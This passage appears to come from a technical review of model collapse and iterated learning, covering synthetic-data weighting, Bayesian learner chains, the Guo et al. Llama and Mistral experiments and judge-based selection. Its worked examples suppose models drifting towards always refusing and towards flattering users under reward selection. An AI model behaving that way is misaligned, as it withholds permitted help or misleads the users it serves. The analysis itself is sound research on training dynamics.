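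Estimating the variance also requires a minimum weight, below which the expected error grows without limit. This minimum is small, about 1% with 100 synthetic samples per round and 0.1% with 1,000.

He and colleagues chose these weights assuming that the synthetic data contain only random error. If the synthetic data also add a constant shift b each generation, the offset settles at b(1 − w)/w, which is 0.618b at the golden-ratio weight but about 9.5b at a weight of 0.095. The weight that best suppresses random error can therefore let a constant shift accumulate to almost ten times its per-generation size.

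### When a small synthetic share spoils scaling

A much more pessimistic result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, who found that as little as one percent of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. They also used linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture. The synthetic labels follow a wrong rule, and c² is the average squared difference between that rule's answers and the true ones. If the synthetic share is q, the error with many examples per feature is approximately

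σ²d/T + q²c²

The first term shrinks as the total number of examples T grows, but the second doesn't, so the error levels off at q²c² unless q approaches zero.

The formula is less alarming than the one percent claim suggests. At q = 0.01, the floor is one ten-thousandth of c². If σ and c are both 1, the floor is as large as ordinary estimation error only once there are 10,000 examples per feature. At q = 0.1, it takes 100. A small synthetic share is therefore mostly a problem for developers who have enormous amounts of data and want very small errors, which roughly describes the leading AI developers.

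Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-2 models trained on mixtures of simple stories and imitations written by another GPT-2. Even a moderate share of imitations made the models improve more slowly as training data was added. The researchers expect the improvement to level off eventually, but they mainly observed the slowdown. When they trained only on imitations, deeper models did better than shallower ones at first but worse beyond about 30 billion tokens, presumably because the deeper models learned the generator's peculiarities more thoroughly.

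Dohmatob and colleagues found that with plentiful real data, the best weight on the synthetic part is close to zero, whereas He and colleagues recommend 38 percent when the amounts of real and synthetic data are equal. The results differ because the two groups assume different kinds of error. He and colleagues assume that the previous generation's estimates scatter around the truth, so averaging helps. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the synthetic source is wrong in a fixed way, so more of its data only reproduces the mistake more precisely. Whether synthetic text helps or harms a chain depends on which kind of error dominates, and a developer can't determine that from the share of synthetic data.

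The floor is also consistent with the limit of 1.64, because Dohmatob and colleagues studied the effect of adding data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied the effect of adding generations. A chain can remain stable over a thousand generations and still gain less from each additional trillion tokens than it would from the same amount of human text.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Much of the public dispute comes from using "model collapse" for different outcomes. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of the term in 28 publications. Three require error on real data to rise: catastrophically, by any amount, or without limit. Four concern the outputs: variety shrinks to nothing, whole categories of real data vanish or blur together, rare cases vanish, or the models produce things the real data never contained. The eighth is a change in the scaling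 law, the relationship between the amount of training data and performance.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on a growing mixture of real and synthetic faces. A standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's group counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

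The definition of collapse matters a great deal for values. If collapse means unlimited error, a trait that an anchor holds at a lasting offset of b/k has not collapsed, even though the model has permanently changed. Results showing that "accumulation avoids collapse" rule out endless deterioration but still allow this kind of permanent change.

The terminology has not settled since. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition. *Context Collapse* (2026) uses two of the eight definitions, unlimited error and vanishing variety. Like Xu and colleagues, it analyzes what happens in almost every chain rather than on average.

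### How realistic is the threat?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on discarding existing data after each training run, which nobody does when training leading models. In practice, synthetic text accumulates alongside existing human text, and developers train on more and better-filtered data each time. Meta, for example, trained the first version of Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third on 15 trillion. Under these conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error, even if the share of human text keeps falling. But they expect models to lose rare cases and perhaps whole categories of real data, though they don't know how many or how fast, and they think scaling laws may change.

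Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that total collapse would take a very long time. In the frequency-copying model, the expected time to total collapse is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. With around a quadrillion tokens of public text, they calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. This is convincing for total collapse, but a behaviour with only a hundred relevant examples can disappear far sooner. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves consider the loss of rare cases the more serious danger.

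Xie and Hu argued in 2026 that collapse is a practical risk wherever developers repeatedly reuse synthetic data, and described it as generally irreversible. That is true of a closed chain, but not if the original data survive and developers can mix them back in. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories already hold large collections of web text from when people wrote most of it.

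A stronger objection is that the web fits neither laboratory design. Its old text is not fully replaced, but new text arrives without reliable labels showing whether a person or a model wrote it. Plain accumulation doesn't need these labels, but the weighting method of He and colleagues does. They rely on watermarks (statistical marks that a generator leaves in its text) and on software that estimates whether a model wrote a passage. Developers have not widely adopted watermarks, and a detector that misclassifies synthetic text as human would give it the extra weight meant for human text.

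The realism argument also covers only pre-training, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. They know of no leading model whose pre-training continued from its predecessor's weights. But a developer who repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own answers may well start each round from the previous round's weights, and that procedure doesn't automatically keep the original data. Since fine-tuning shapes much of what a model refuses or recommends, replacing the old data each round is a more plausible design for studying changes in values than for studying changes in general knowledge.

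### Changing the training loss

Training may be able to reduce the influence of synthetic text even when nobody can label it. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that a model gives unusually high probability to text it wrote itself. Its training loss, truncated cross-entropy, ignores every token to which the model already gives more than a set probability, such as 0.9, so the model learns only from tokens it finds harder to predict.

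They tested it mainly on small Llama and Gemma models over six stages. At each stage, the latest model regenerated the whole previous dataset, and the researchers added one new batch of human text and continued training from the latest weights. The human share of the data fell from 100 percent to about 15 percent. They report that models trained with their method could take in more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before performance fell below a threshold.

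Their design is harsher than ordinary accumulation because earlier human text does not survive in its original form. If every regenerated batch is shifted by b, the average of the pool moves by b/2 per generation, despite the fresh human text. The human share falls in the same way under accumulation with equal batches, but there the movement slows almost to nothing because old text stays unchanged instead of passing through the newest model again.

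The new loss counteracts narrowing only up to a point. In a demonstration with a bell curve, biased sampling shrank the variance in every generation, and ignoring the most probable samples expanded it again. A threshold of 0.85 delayed the collapse substantially, but at 0.80 the variance could grow without limit. The method needs these two opposing effects to balance, and it has no outside reference to correct it if they don't. It also depends on the model's confidence in the words, regardless of their content, so a slanted statement trains the next generation as usual if the model assigns its words only moderate probability.

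## How a learner's own biases pull the chain

Neutral drift assumes a learner that copies the frequencies in its data. Real learners also have biases, which matter most when the data are scarce or ambiguous. If each generation of a model learns from a handful of unclear refusals and resolves the ambiguity the same way, the chain moves in that direction. For one idealised kind of learner, we can calculate exactly where such a chain ends up.

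### A theorem about Bayesian learners

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, considered learners who choose among a set of hypotheses, such as possible languages. Each hypothesis h has a prior probability P(h), and someone who holds h produces data d with probability P(d|h). After seeing d, the learner gives h the posterior probability

P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h) / P(d)

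where P(d) is the average of P(d|h) over the prior. The learner then draws one hypothesis at random according to these posterior probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner. All the learners share the same prior and the same P(d|h).

Under these assumptions, the probability that the nth learner holds h approaches P(h) as n grows, whatever data the first learner saw. To see why, suppose that one generation's hypothesis already follows the prior. Its data then follow P(d), and the next learner adopts hypothesis i with probability

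Σ P(i|d)P(d) = Σ P(d|i)P(i) = P(i)

where both sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second works because the probabilities of everything that i could produce add up to 1. So a chain that has reached the prior stays there.

Chains that start elsewhere move towards the prior because iterated learning is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. Gibbs sampling generates pairs (d, h) from a complicated joint distribution by drawing h given the current d, then d given the new h, and repeating. The distribution of the pairs eventually converges to the joint distribution from any starting point, typically at a geometric rate. In iterated learning, each learner makes one draw of h and one of d. The influence of the original data fades because they enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every generation.

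The chain must be able to get from any hypothesis to any other. If two hypotheses never produce the same data and learners make no errors, a chain that starts at one of them never leaves it. Griffiths and Kalish call such states sinks. When a chain has several sinks, the one it ends up in depends on where it started.

Griffiths and Kalish use a learner's prior to summarize everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including limited memory and experience in other areas. It doesn't have to be innate or a conscious belief. A fine-tuned language model presumably gets most of its prior from pre-training. The assumption of a shared prior therefore suits a restart chain but not a continuation, where the prior changes along the chain.

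### Two hypotheses and one example

Suppose that A means "refuse this kind of request" and B means "answer it", with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. Each learner sees one example of the previous learner's behaviour, which is wrong 10 percent of the time. A learner who sees a refusal gives A a posterior probability of

0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.973

and a learner who sees an answer gives it

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.308

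If the previous learner held A, the next one sees a refusal 90 percent of the time and adopts A with probability 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308, or about 0.91. If the previous learner held B, the probability is 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308, or about 0.37. With x as the current probability of A, these two figures combine into

next x = 0.8 + 0.53(x − 0.8)

This is the one-trait equation with a reference value of 0.8 and a = 0.53. Among chains that start at B, 37 percent hold A after one generation, 57 percent after two and 77 percent after five. Individual chains keep switching between A and B, spending 80 percent of their time at A in the long run, so only the distribution across chains converges.

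Suppose instead that each learner always picks the hypothesis with the higher posterior probability rather than drawing at random. With an error rate of 10 percent, it picks A after a refusal and B after an answer. Each hypothesis then persists with probability 0.9, so the chain ends up at A half the time. This result is the same for any prior between 0.5 and 0.9.

With an error rate of 30 percent, even a learner who sees an answer against A gives A a posterior probability of 0.63. It therefore picks A whatever it sees, and so does every later learner. For this prior, the switch to always picking A happens abruptly at an error rate of exactly 20 percent.

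Giving each generation a second example also changes the outcome. At a 10 percent error rate, a learner who sees one refusal and one answer falls back on the prior and picks A. A chain at A therefore moves to B only if both examples are wrong, a 1 percent chance, while a chain at B moves to A if at least one example is wrong, a 19 percent chance. As a result, the chain spends 95 percent of its time at A.

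| Examples per generation | Error rate | Share at A, random draw from the posterior | Share at A, likeliest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 95% |

Learners that pick the most likely hypothesis can thus ignore a strong bias or turn a slight one into near-certainty. Griffiths and Kalish give a formula for two hypotheses that lead to the same behaviour in some share of situations, where learners can't use an example to tell the hypotheses apart. If that share is one half and the error rate is 1 percent, learners who each see one example end up with the favoured hypothesis 99 percent of the time, even if its prior probability is only 0.51.

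This second kind of learner may be the better model of a training chain. Griffiths and Kalish point out that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights, can also count as a way of finding the likeliest hypothesis. If so, predicting where a chain will end up requires knowing the error rate and the amount of data as well as what the base model favours.

### More data slow the pull

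When learners draw from the posterior, more data makes the chain approach the prior much more slowly but doesn't change where it ends up. With one example per generation, the distance to the prior halves in about 1.1 generations. With ten, a learner almost always identifies its predecessor's hypothesis correctly, so halving the distance takes about 290 generations. A developer might never notice the pull on a behaviour that the training data illustrate many times, but a behaviour with only one or two ambiguous examples could revert to the base model's preference almost immediately.

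Learners can be kept from returning to the prior if the sample grows along the chain. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved that for a finite set of hypotheses the sample only has to grow with the logarithm of the generation number. This is enough to keep the total risk of confusing two hypotheses small over infinitely many generations, because the probability of confusing them falls exponentially with sample size. For the two-hypothesis case, their formula requires 34 examples in the first generation, 77 in the thousandth and 120 in the millionth. Every learner in a chain that starts at B then has at least a 95 percent chance of holding B.

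This requirement is much milder than the one Xu and colleagues found for an estimated average, where the sample must grow slightly faster than the generation number. Chazelle and Wang reach a similar rate for their continuous case. Some of a small error in a continuous quantity always remains, whereas a learner that must choose between refusing and answering can recover the original exactly from imperfect data.

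### Chains of people and of small networks

Kalish and colleagues confirmed the theorem's prediction in *Iterated Learning* (2007), using chains of people that settled on a rising line. According to Chazelle and Wang, the first participant saw 20 points scattered around a falling line, so the bias had reversed the original relationship after nine rounds. They note that the experiment fails if one person plays all the roles, because that person remembers the earlier rounds. This memory has the same effect as keeping the original data.

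Languages passed from learner to learner tend to become easier to learn. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) describes how unstructured languages become compositional after repeated transmission through small samples, so that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts. Learners who have seen only part of a language can still reconstruct a regular rule, but they have to guess at exceptions they haven't seen.

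Artificial neural networks can produce similar results from a slight bias. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with ten simple networks in each of 300 generations. Such networks learn monotone quantifiers more easily than other quantifiers. "At least three" is monotone because it remains true as the number grows, while "an even number of" is not. The chains started from random quantifiers and came to produce monotone ones.

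### Measuring a language model's prior

If a chain converges to the learner's prior, running one is a way to measure that prior, which nobody can observe directly. Zhu and Griffiths tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024). In one task, they told the model the current age of a random man and asked how long he would live. A program then drew a new age between 1 and the predicted lifespan and put it into a fresh prompt. The weights never changed, so every "learner" in the chain was the same model.

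Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps at a temperature of 1. They estimated that the chains for lifespans settled after two steps, those for cake-baking times after three, and those for film revenues after eleven. That left only one step to check that the film revenue chains had settled. The resulting distributions broadly resembled those from earlier experiments with people, though for two of the three kinds of task they had to compare them by eye because the human data were available only as graphs.

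They also tested whether the measured priors could predict GPT-4's separate answers about how strongly one thing causes another. Predictions based on the measured prior correlated at 0.86 with the model's answers, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72. The measured priors therefore captured something real about the model, but they improved the predictions only slightly.

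Their coin-flip result is harder to interpret. At each step, GPT-4 was given ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. The program then simulated ten flips at the predicted rate for the next step. Most chains moved towards all heads or all tails, as chains of people do. If this is GPT-4's prior, it puts most of its weight on coins that land on the same side nearly every time.

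Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. A model that is shown seven heads in ten flips and predicts 70 in a hundred is just copying the observed rate. The chain then becomes the neutral drift process with n = 10. Its expected variety halves every 6.6 steps, and about 28 percent remains after twelve. All such chains end at all heads or all tails, even if the model has no expectations about coins. If an observer mistakes this outcome for the model's belief, Cui and Yu call the inferred belief a "false prior".

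Cui and Yu test for this by varying the starting point, and GPT-4o mini failed the test. The share of its chains that ended at all heads matched the share of heads at the start, as neutral drift predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same distribution from every start, and none of these distributions was concentrated at the extremes. The two Claude models' predictions clustered around one half. On the lifespan task, the starting point did not affect where the chains ended up for any of the six models. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so their results offer another plausible explanation for Zhu and Griffiths's coin result but do not show that it was wrong.

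GPT-4o's chains almost always ended at all heads because the model avoided predicting zero heads, not because it expected coins to favour heads. Its chains therefore couldn't get stuck at all tails, but they could still get stuck at all heads. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, avoided predicting all heads, and its chains ended at all tails. In both cases, a small quirk in a rare situation determined where the whole chain ended. Refusals could similarly drift towards "always refuse" if a model would move from "never refuse" to "sometimes refuse" but not from "always refuse" back to "sometimes refuse".

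The test detects copying better than it detects determinism. Suppose a model always adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the ten flips before it calculates the rate. The data fully determine its answer, yet its chains lose a sixth of their average distance from one half at every step, and the effect of their starting points soon fades. Agreement between chains from different starts therefore shows that something pulls them together, but not that the model draws its answers from a posterior.

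Some chains remain influenced by their starting point for an extremely long time. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) repeatedly hid a random word in a sentence and let BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words, fill the gap. Some chains kept the same sentence for 5,000 rounds. Once a sentence contains "Papua New Guinea", for instance, the model is unlikely to change any one of the three words while the other two remain. They solved this by restarting chains at random with a small probability. Without these restarts, it would be easy to mistake a temporary stop for an attractor.

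### Amplification in language models

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues applied the theory to language models that learn from one another's output. They assumed that a model treats the examples in its prompt roughly as a Bayesian learner would. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, under this assumption repeated rounds steadily amplify the biases in the model's prior.

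"Amplify" can mean two things here. In a chain of learners that draw from the posterior, a bias grows only until it matches the prior. In Ren's analysis it can grow further, until all the probability is on the hypothesis with the highest prior among those that remain possible. If the prior gave that hypothesis 80 percent, its probability would end at 80 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second. The amplified bias may be harmful or useful, and a developer can change which hypothesis ends up with all the probability by ruling some out.

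*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) describes such apparent drift as adaptation, in which text gradually comes to suit models better than people. This description fits a chain that converges to the model's prior, but not one that merely copies text and loses variety by chance.

### Ten generations of Llama and Mistral

Guo and colleagues carried out the most detailed test of iterated learning theory in a training chain. The test followed a suggestion in *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, a letter to *Nature* by Smith, Kirby and colleagues (2024). Guo's team used Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two openly available models from 2023, and ran each condition five times for ten generations. In every generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with the least likely tokens excluded. The team then trained the base model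 on this text for three passes to produce the next generation.

Their main measure, systematicity, is the correlation between how similar two sentences are in meaning and in grammatical form. The theory predicts that systematicity should first rise, as the chain removes irregularities, and then fall, because nothing requires the text to communicate. In experiments with people, languages that only have to be learnable become degenerate, with too few distinctions to be useful, while languages that people also have to use for communication keep their structure.

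In Llama's chains without a filter, systematicity rose from 0.41 in the starting text to 0.47 in the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Mistral's values were 0.41, 0.48 and 0.34. A separate test, in which the models translated unfamiliar sentences into logical notation, showed the same rise and fall. Without noise, the one-trait equation cannot produce this pattern when a is between 0 and 1, because it moves a trait steadily towards its resting value, so at least two processes must be involved.

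Guo and colleagues used their chains from the artificial, perfectly regular corpus to test whether the early rise in systematicity came merely from cleaning up messy human text. Systematicity in these chains started at 0.52, reached 0.54 in the third generation and fell to 0.33 by the tenth. The researchers take the small rise as proof that cleaning up is not the cause. But the rise was only 0.02, compared with 0.06 for ordinary text, and five runs of the same condition differed by up to 0.04 at the end, so most of the original rise might well have come from cleaning up.

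The regular text provides better evidence for an attractor, because the gap between the two kinds of chain narrowed from 0.11 to 0.02. It shrank by about 16 percent per generation, as it would if a were 0.84.

They also compared three ways of choosing each generation's training text. One kept everything, one kept a random 70 percent, and one kept the 70 percent that scored best on tests of question answering, logical consistency and summarising. A larger model, Llama 2 13B, did the scoring. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B after ten generations.

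| Measure | Starting text | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar sentences | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Share of regular word forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Discarding text at random made no detectable difference, so the benefit came from the scores and not from using less data. A scorer from a different model family, Flan-T5-XL, gave almost the same systematicity, 0.47. But the filter moved the chain away from its starting point, and the result looks like preservation only in comparison with the unfiltered chain. Systematicity rose to 0.51 by the fifth generation, well above the 0.43 that Guo and colleagues measured in human text, and regular word forms still became more common.

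### Bias or sampling error?

Rare grammatical constructions disappeared first in these chains. The rarest quarter kept 32 percent of its original variety, measured as entropy, compared with 88 percent for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as "it was Mary who left", lasted an average of 4.2 generations by the researchers' definition, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence structures. Guo and colleagues argue that ordinary model collapse would cause uniform loss, so it cannot explain this order.

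Neutral drift, however, also removes rare items first. The study reports a correlation of 0.73 between the logarithm of a construction's frequency and how long it survived, so frequency alone accounts for about half of the variation. The rest may reflect a bias against constructions that depend on context, but the study did not compare the losses with a neutral drift calculation like Le's.

The change in verb forms is better evidence of a bias, although Guo and colleagues treat it only as a check on their set-up. Regular forms rose from 62 to 87 percent in English, from 48 to 70 percent in German and from 71 to 91 percent in Turkish. By the third generation, the models wrote "wringed" instead of "wrung". Copying with sampling error would usually have removed "wringed", which is much rarer than "wrung" in human English, so something in the models or the procedure must have favoured the regular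 form.

### Where the chains were heading

Guo and colleagues conclude that their chains approached an attractor that represents the model's prior over language. They point out that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between runs, a measure of how much they differ, fell from 0.042 at the start to 0.019 in the tenth generation. In a random walk, the runs would have spread apart.

Part of this agreement comes from the restart design, in which the shared base model pulls every run in the same direction. The runs also lost rare words and constructions, which alone may make their texts look more alike. The estimates are rough because there were only five runs, and Guo and colleagues note that their nominal 95 percent confidence intervals would contain the true value only 81 to 83 percent of the time.

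The chains also may not have settled by the tenth generation. Guo and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that 95 percent of the change would be complete by generation 17. On that curve, the steps in the last three generations should be about a quarter as large as the first. But the share of regular English verb forms rose by 0.02 to 0.03 per generation throughout, with little slowing. Over ten generations, that looks more like a trend than an approach to an attractor, although a share cannot exceed 100 percent.

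In ordinary text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank raised to a power, the Zipf exponent. A smaller exponent means that words are used more evenly, so its fall from 1.07 to 0.82 doesn't show the narrowing that Guo and colleagues infer from it. If word frequencies followed this formula exactly, the most common word's share of the text would fall from about 13 percent to 4 percent, and the entropy of a single word would rise from 9.4 to 11.7 bits, even allowing for the smaller vocabulary. The number of different words fell by half, from about 28,400 to 14,200, which is much clearer evidence of narrowing.

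The largest difficulty is that the chains moved away from the base model's own output. In the procedure that Guo and colleagues describe, the base model writes the first generation's text before any fine-tuning. A learner's output before it sees any data reflects its prior, so if fine-tuning worked like drawing from a posterior, this text would already show what the chain converges to. On average, the chains should then have stayed near their first-generation values. Instead, systematicity fell from 0.43 to 0.31, and the share of regular verb forms rose from 64 to 87 percent.

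Repeated sampling at a low temperature probably explains some of the difference. After ten generations, systematicity was 0.24 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.31 at 0.8 and 0.37 at 1.0. Guo and colleagues interpret temperature as a control on how fast the chain approaches its prior, but ten generations are too few to show whether it changes the speed, the end point or both. Fine-tuning may also behave more like picking the likeliest hypothesis, which can move a chain well past the prior. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows when fine-tuning approximates Bayesian learning.

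The base model's own behaviour may therefore be a poor predictor of where a restart chain will settle on a trait such as a tendency to refuse. Changing the sampling temperature or the amount of training text could make a chain with the same base model settle somewhere else.

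## Filters and judges that choose the next round's data

In the chains of Guo and colleagues, a quality filter raised systematicity above its level in human text. Most developers who train models on model-written text use a filter of some kind. A person, an automatic test or another model judges the outputs, and only those selected reach the next generation. Like natural selection, this gives the chain a direction, which sampling error does not.

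### The selection formula

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when such choices repeat. In each round the model produces K candidates, and each candidate x has a score r(x), called its reward. The judge picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r(x)). The next model learns only from the picked outputs. If K is very large and the new model reproduces the distribution of picked outputs exactly, then

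new p(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) over the model's outputs)

The division only makes the probabilities sum to 1. After t rounds with the same judge, each output's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(t × r(x)).

Suppose that 10 percent of a model's answers flatter the user, and that flattery earns 0.1 more reward. The ratio of flattering answers to others starts at 1 to 9 and grows by 10.5 percent per round. After 50 rounds it has grown by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, and 94 percent of answers are flattering. The share rises only from 10 to 10.9 percent in the first round, and by at most 2.5 percentage points in any round. The logarithm of the ratio, called the log-odds, follows a pure trend, rising by exactly 0.1 every round.

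Selection is weaker when there are fewer candidates to choose from, because candidates of the same kind often compete with each other. When differences in reward are small, selection among K candidates works at (K − 1)/K of its full strength. After 50 rounds, flattery would reach 57 percent with two candidates per choice and 82 percent with four, the number of images that the image generator Midjourney offers its users.

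With 1,000 selected answers per round, sampling error typically moves a share of 10 percent by 0.95 percentage points in the first round, about as much as selection does. Over 50 rounds, however, sampling error alone would typically move the share by about 7 points, while selection moves it by 84. Collecting more answers reduces sampling error but does not weaken the effect of selection.

A behaviour the judge favours can still disappear by chance when data are scarce. With 100 answers per round, a standard formula from population genetics gives a behaviour with this advantage a 14 percent chance of dying out if it starts in 10 percent of answers, and an 82 percent chance if it starts in 1 percent.

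### Where a fixed judge leads

Ferbach and colleagues proved that repeated rounds of selection and training eventually put all of the model's probability on the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce. In each round, the average of exp(r), where r is the reward, rises by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so progress is fast while rewards vary widely and stops once they are all equal.

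They also found a close link to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn high reward but penalises it for moving away from its starting point. In the idealised case, t rounds of selection give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t, so fifty gentle rounds have the same effect as one round of RLHF with a very weak penalty.

The experiments used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round it produced 50,000 images, and 2,500 of them went into the next round's training. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely an image was to show an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds.

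A second experiment, more relevant to values, used the classifier's confidence in whatever class it detected as the reward. This reward favoured no class by design, but the class shares still became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A judge that scores answers for clarity could similarly shift a model's opinions if answers expressing certain opinions happen to score slightly higher.

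Mixing in original data limits this kind of drift. When Ferbach and colleagues mixed two parts real images with one part selected images, the class shares stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and levelled off. In the flattery example, the rise would stop at about 29 percent if original data made up a tenth of each round's data.

### When an imperfect judge is good enough

Selection can also remove errors, and Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good a judge has to be for that. In their model, a generator sorts examples into two classes and gets a share p of them wrong. The judge keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the remaining labels becomes perfect if

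p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and wrong about everything if p is above that threshold. The condition means that most of the labels that survive are correct. A judge that keeps 80 percent of correct labels and 40 percent of wrong ones can cope with a generator that is wrong up to two thirds of the time. Without a judge, the limit is one half.

Feng and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on 200,000 examples to compute eigenvalues, which are numbers that characterise a matrix. The network often produced an accurate answer but failed to rank it first. Its top answer was accurate to within one percent for only 20 percent of matrices, while at least one of its 50 leading candidates was that accurate for 60 percent.

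A new network trained on ten million unfiltered answers did worse than the network that wrote them, while a perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. Networks trained on filtered answers began to outperform the original at a threshold of about 0.65, which corresponds to a judge that lets through 54 percent of the wrong answers. Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the original network's error rate, as their theory requires, but that network's accuracy of 20 percent implies an error rate of 80 percent, so the agreement is loose.

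They also had Llama 2 7B write news summaries and compared several ways of judging them. Comparing them with human-written summaries worked best. Llama 3 writes better summaries than Llama 2 but was hardly better than random choice as a judge, while selecting by Llama 2's own confidence produced a better next model.

Llama 2 probably succeeded as its own judge because its choices changed the mix of articles that the next model learned from. Many of the articles were ones Llama 2 had not trained on, and it was more confident on the easy ones, so it favoured those. Judging itself brought no gain in the eigenvalue task, where the network could only choose between answers to the same problem.

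### Early gains and later reversals

Feng's experiments cover a single round. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied many rounds, using linear regression and a judge that accepts a data point only if it lies close enough to the judge's own prediction. They proved that the model's estimate converges geometrically to the judge's estimate, provided that the sample size keeps growing. In the one-trait equation, the judge's estimate replaces m. A stricter judge makes the model's estimate converge faster, but to the same value.

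A biased judge can therefore help at first and do harm later. If the true value is 0, the model starts at 1, the judge's estimate is −0.3, and a = 0.8, the model's error falls from 1 to 0.04 in six rounds, then grows on the other side of the true value and settles at 0.3. The judge's bias is constant, but it is hidden while the model's error is larger and in the opposite direction.

Yi and colleagues found early gains followed by a plateau in two experiments. In one, a generator of handwritten digits started from 500 real images and trained for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by a judge trained on 60,000 real images. Its score on a standard measure of image error fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker judges, the gains stopped early or reversed.

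The other experiment ran for 15 rounds with SmolLM2-135M, a small language model that wrote news summaries. With filtering, the model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while unfiltered training left it about where it began. The filter scored each summary by its word overlap with a human-written one, so every round still relied on human text. The researchers assessed progress with the same measure on new articles, so they would not have detected it if the model had learned to raise word overlap without summarising any better.

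### Two judges with different preferences

Text often passes more than one judge, for example a developer who selects training data and a public that decides which outputs to share. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, analysed this sequence over unlimited rounds. If the judges share some favourites, only those outputs survive and each judge's other favourites disappear, so closer agreement doesn't protect variety. Falahati and colleagues conclude that if the judges share no favourites, the developer determines which outputs can survive and the public chooses among them.

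They also prove that when the favourites differ, no such process can simultaneously keep both sides' favourites, give both sides equal influence, and reach an outcome that doesn't depend on the first model.

The developer's dominance doesn't follow from the selection formula alone. With many candidates, selection by two judges in succession multiplies an output's probability by exp(r₁ + r₂), in either order. The chain would then end where the sum of the two rewards is highest, which may be a compromise that is neither side's first choice.

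Their test with GPT-2 does not settle whether the developer's preference dominates or the result is a compromise. The average sentence length settled at around four words. The public judge preferred five to six words, but the article gives the developer's preferred range as one to three in one place and three to four in another. Four words is a compromise under the first range and supports the developer's dominance under the second. Vo and colleagues point out that length is only a surface property, so the test is indirect evidence about values.

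### Judges that change with the model

People may come to like what they often see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this by assuming that the judge's preferences move a small share β of the way towards the model's average output in every round. With no outside data, any output whose features differ from those of the others can then become a stable end point. Which one the chain reaches depends on which output gains an early advantage.

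In the CIFAR-10 experiment, when the judge initially preferred aeroplanes, their share of the images rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When the judge initially preferred cats, the model came to produce mostly cats. But β was only 0.01, so at most 18 percent of the judge's original preference could change in 20 rounds, and a fixed judge would probably have produced nearly the same result. The experiment is therefore better evidence of strong selection than of people and models changing together.

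When 90 percent of each round's data came from real images, the class shares stayed nearly even from both starting points. However, at this experiment's settings, the proof that outside data lead to a single end point requires a synthetic share below about one in ten billion. The proof uses worst-case constants, so it gives little indication of how much real data a developer needs.

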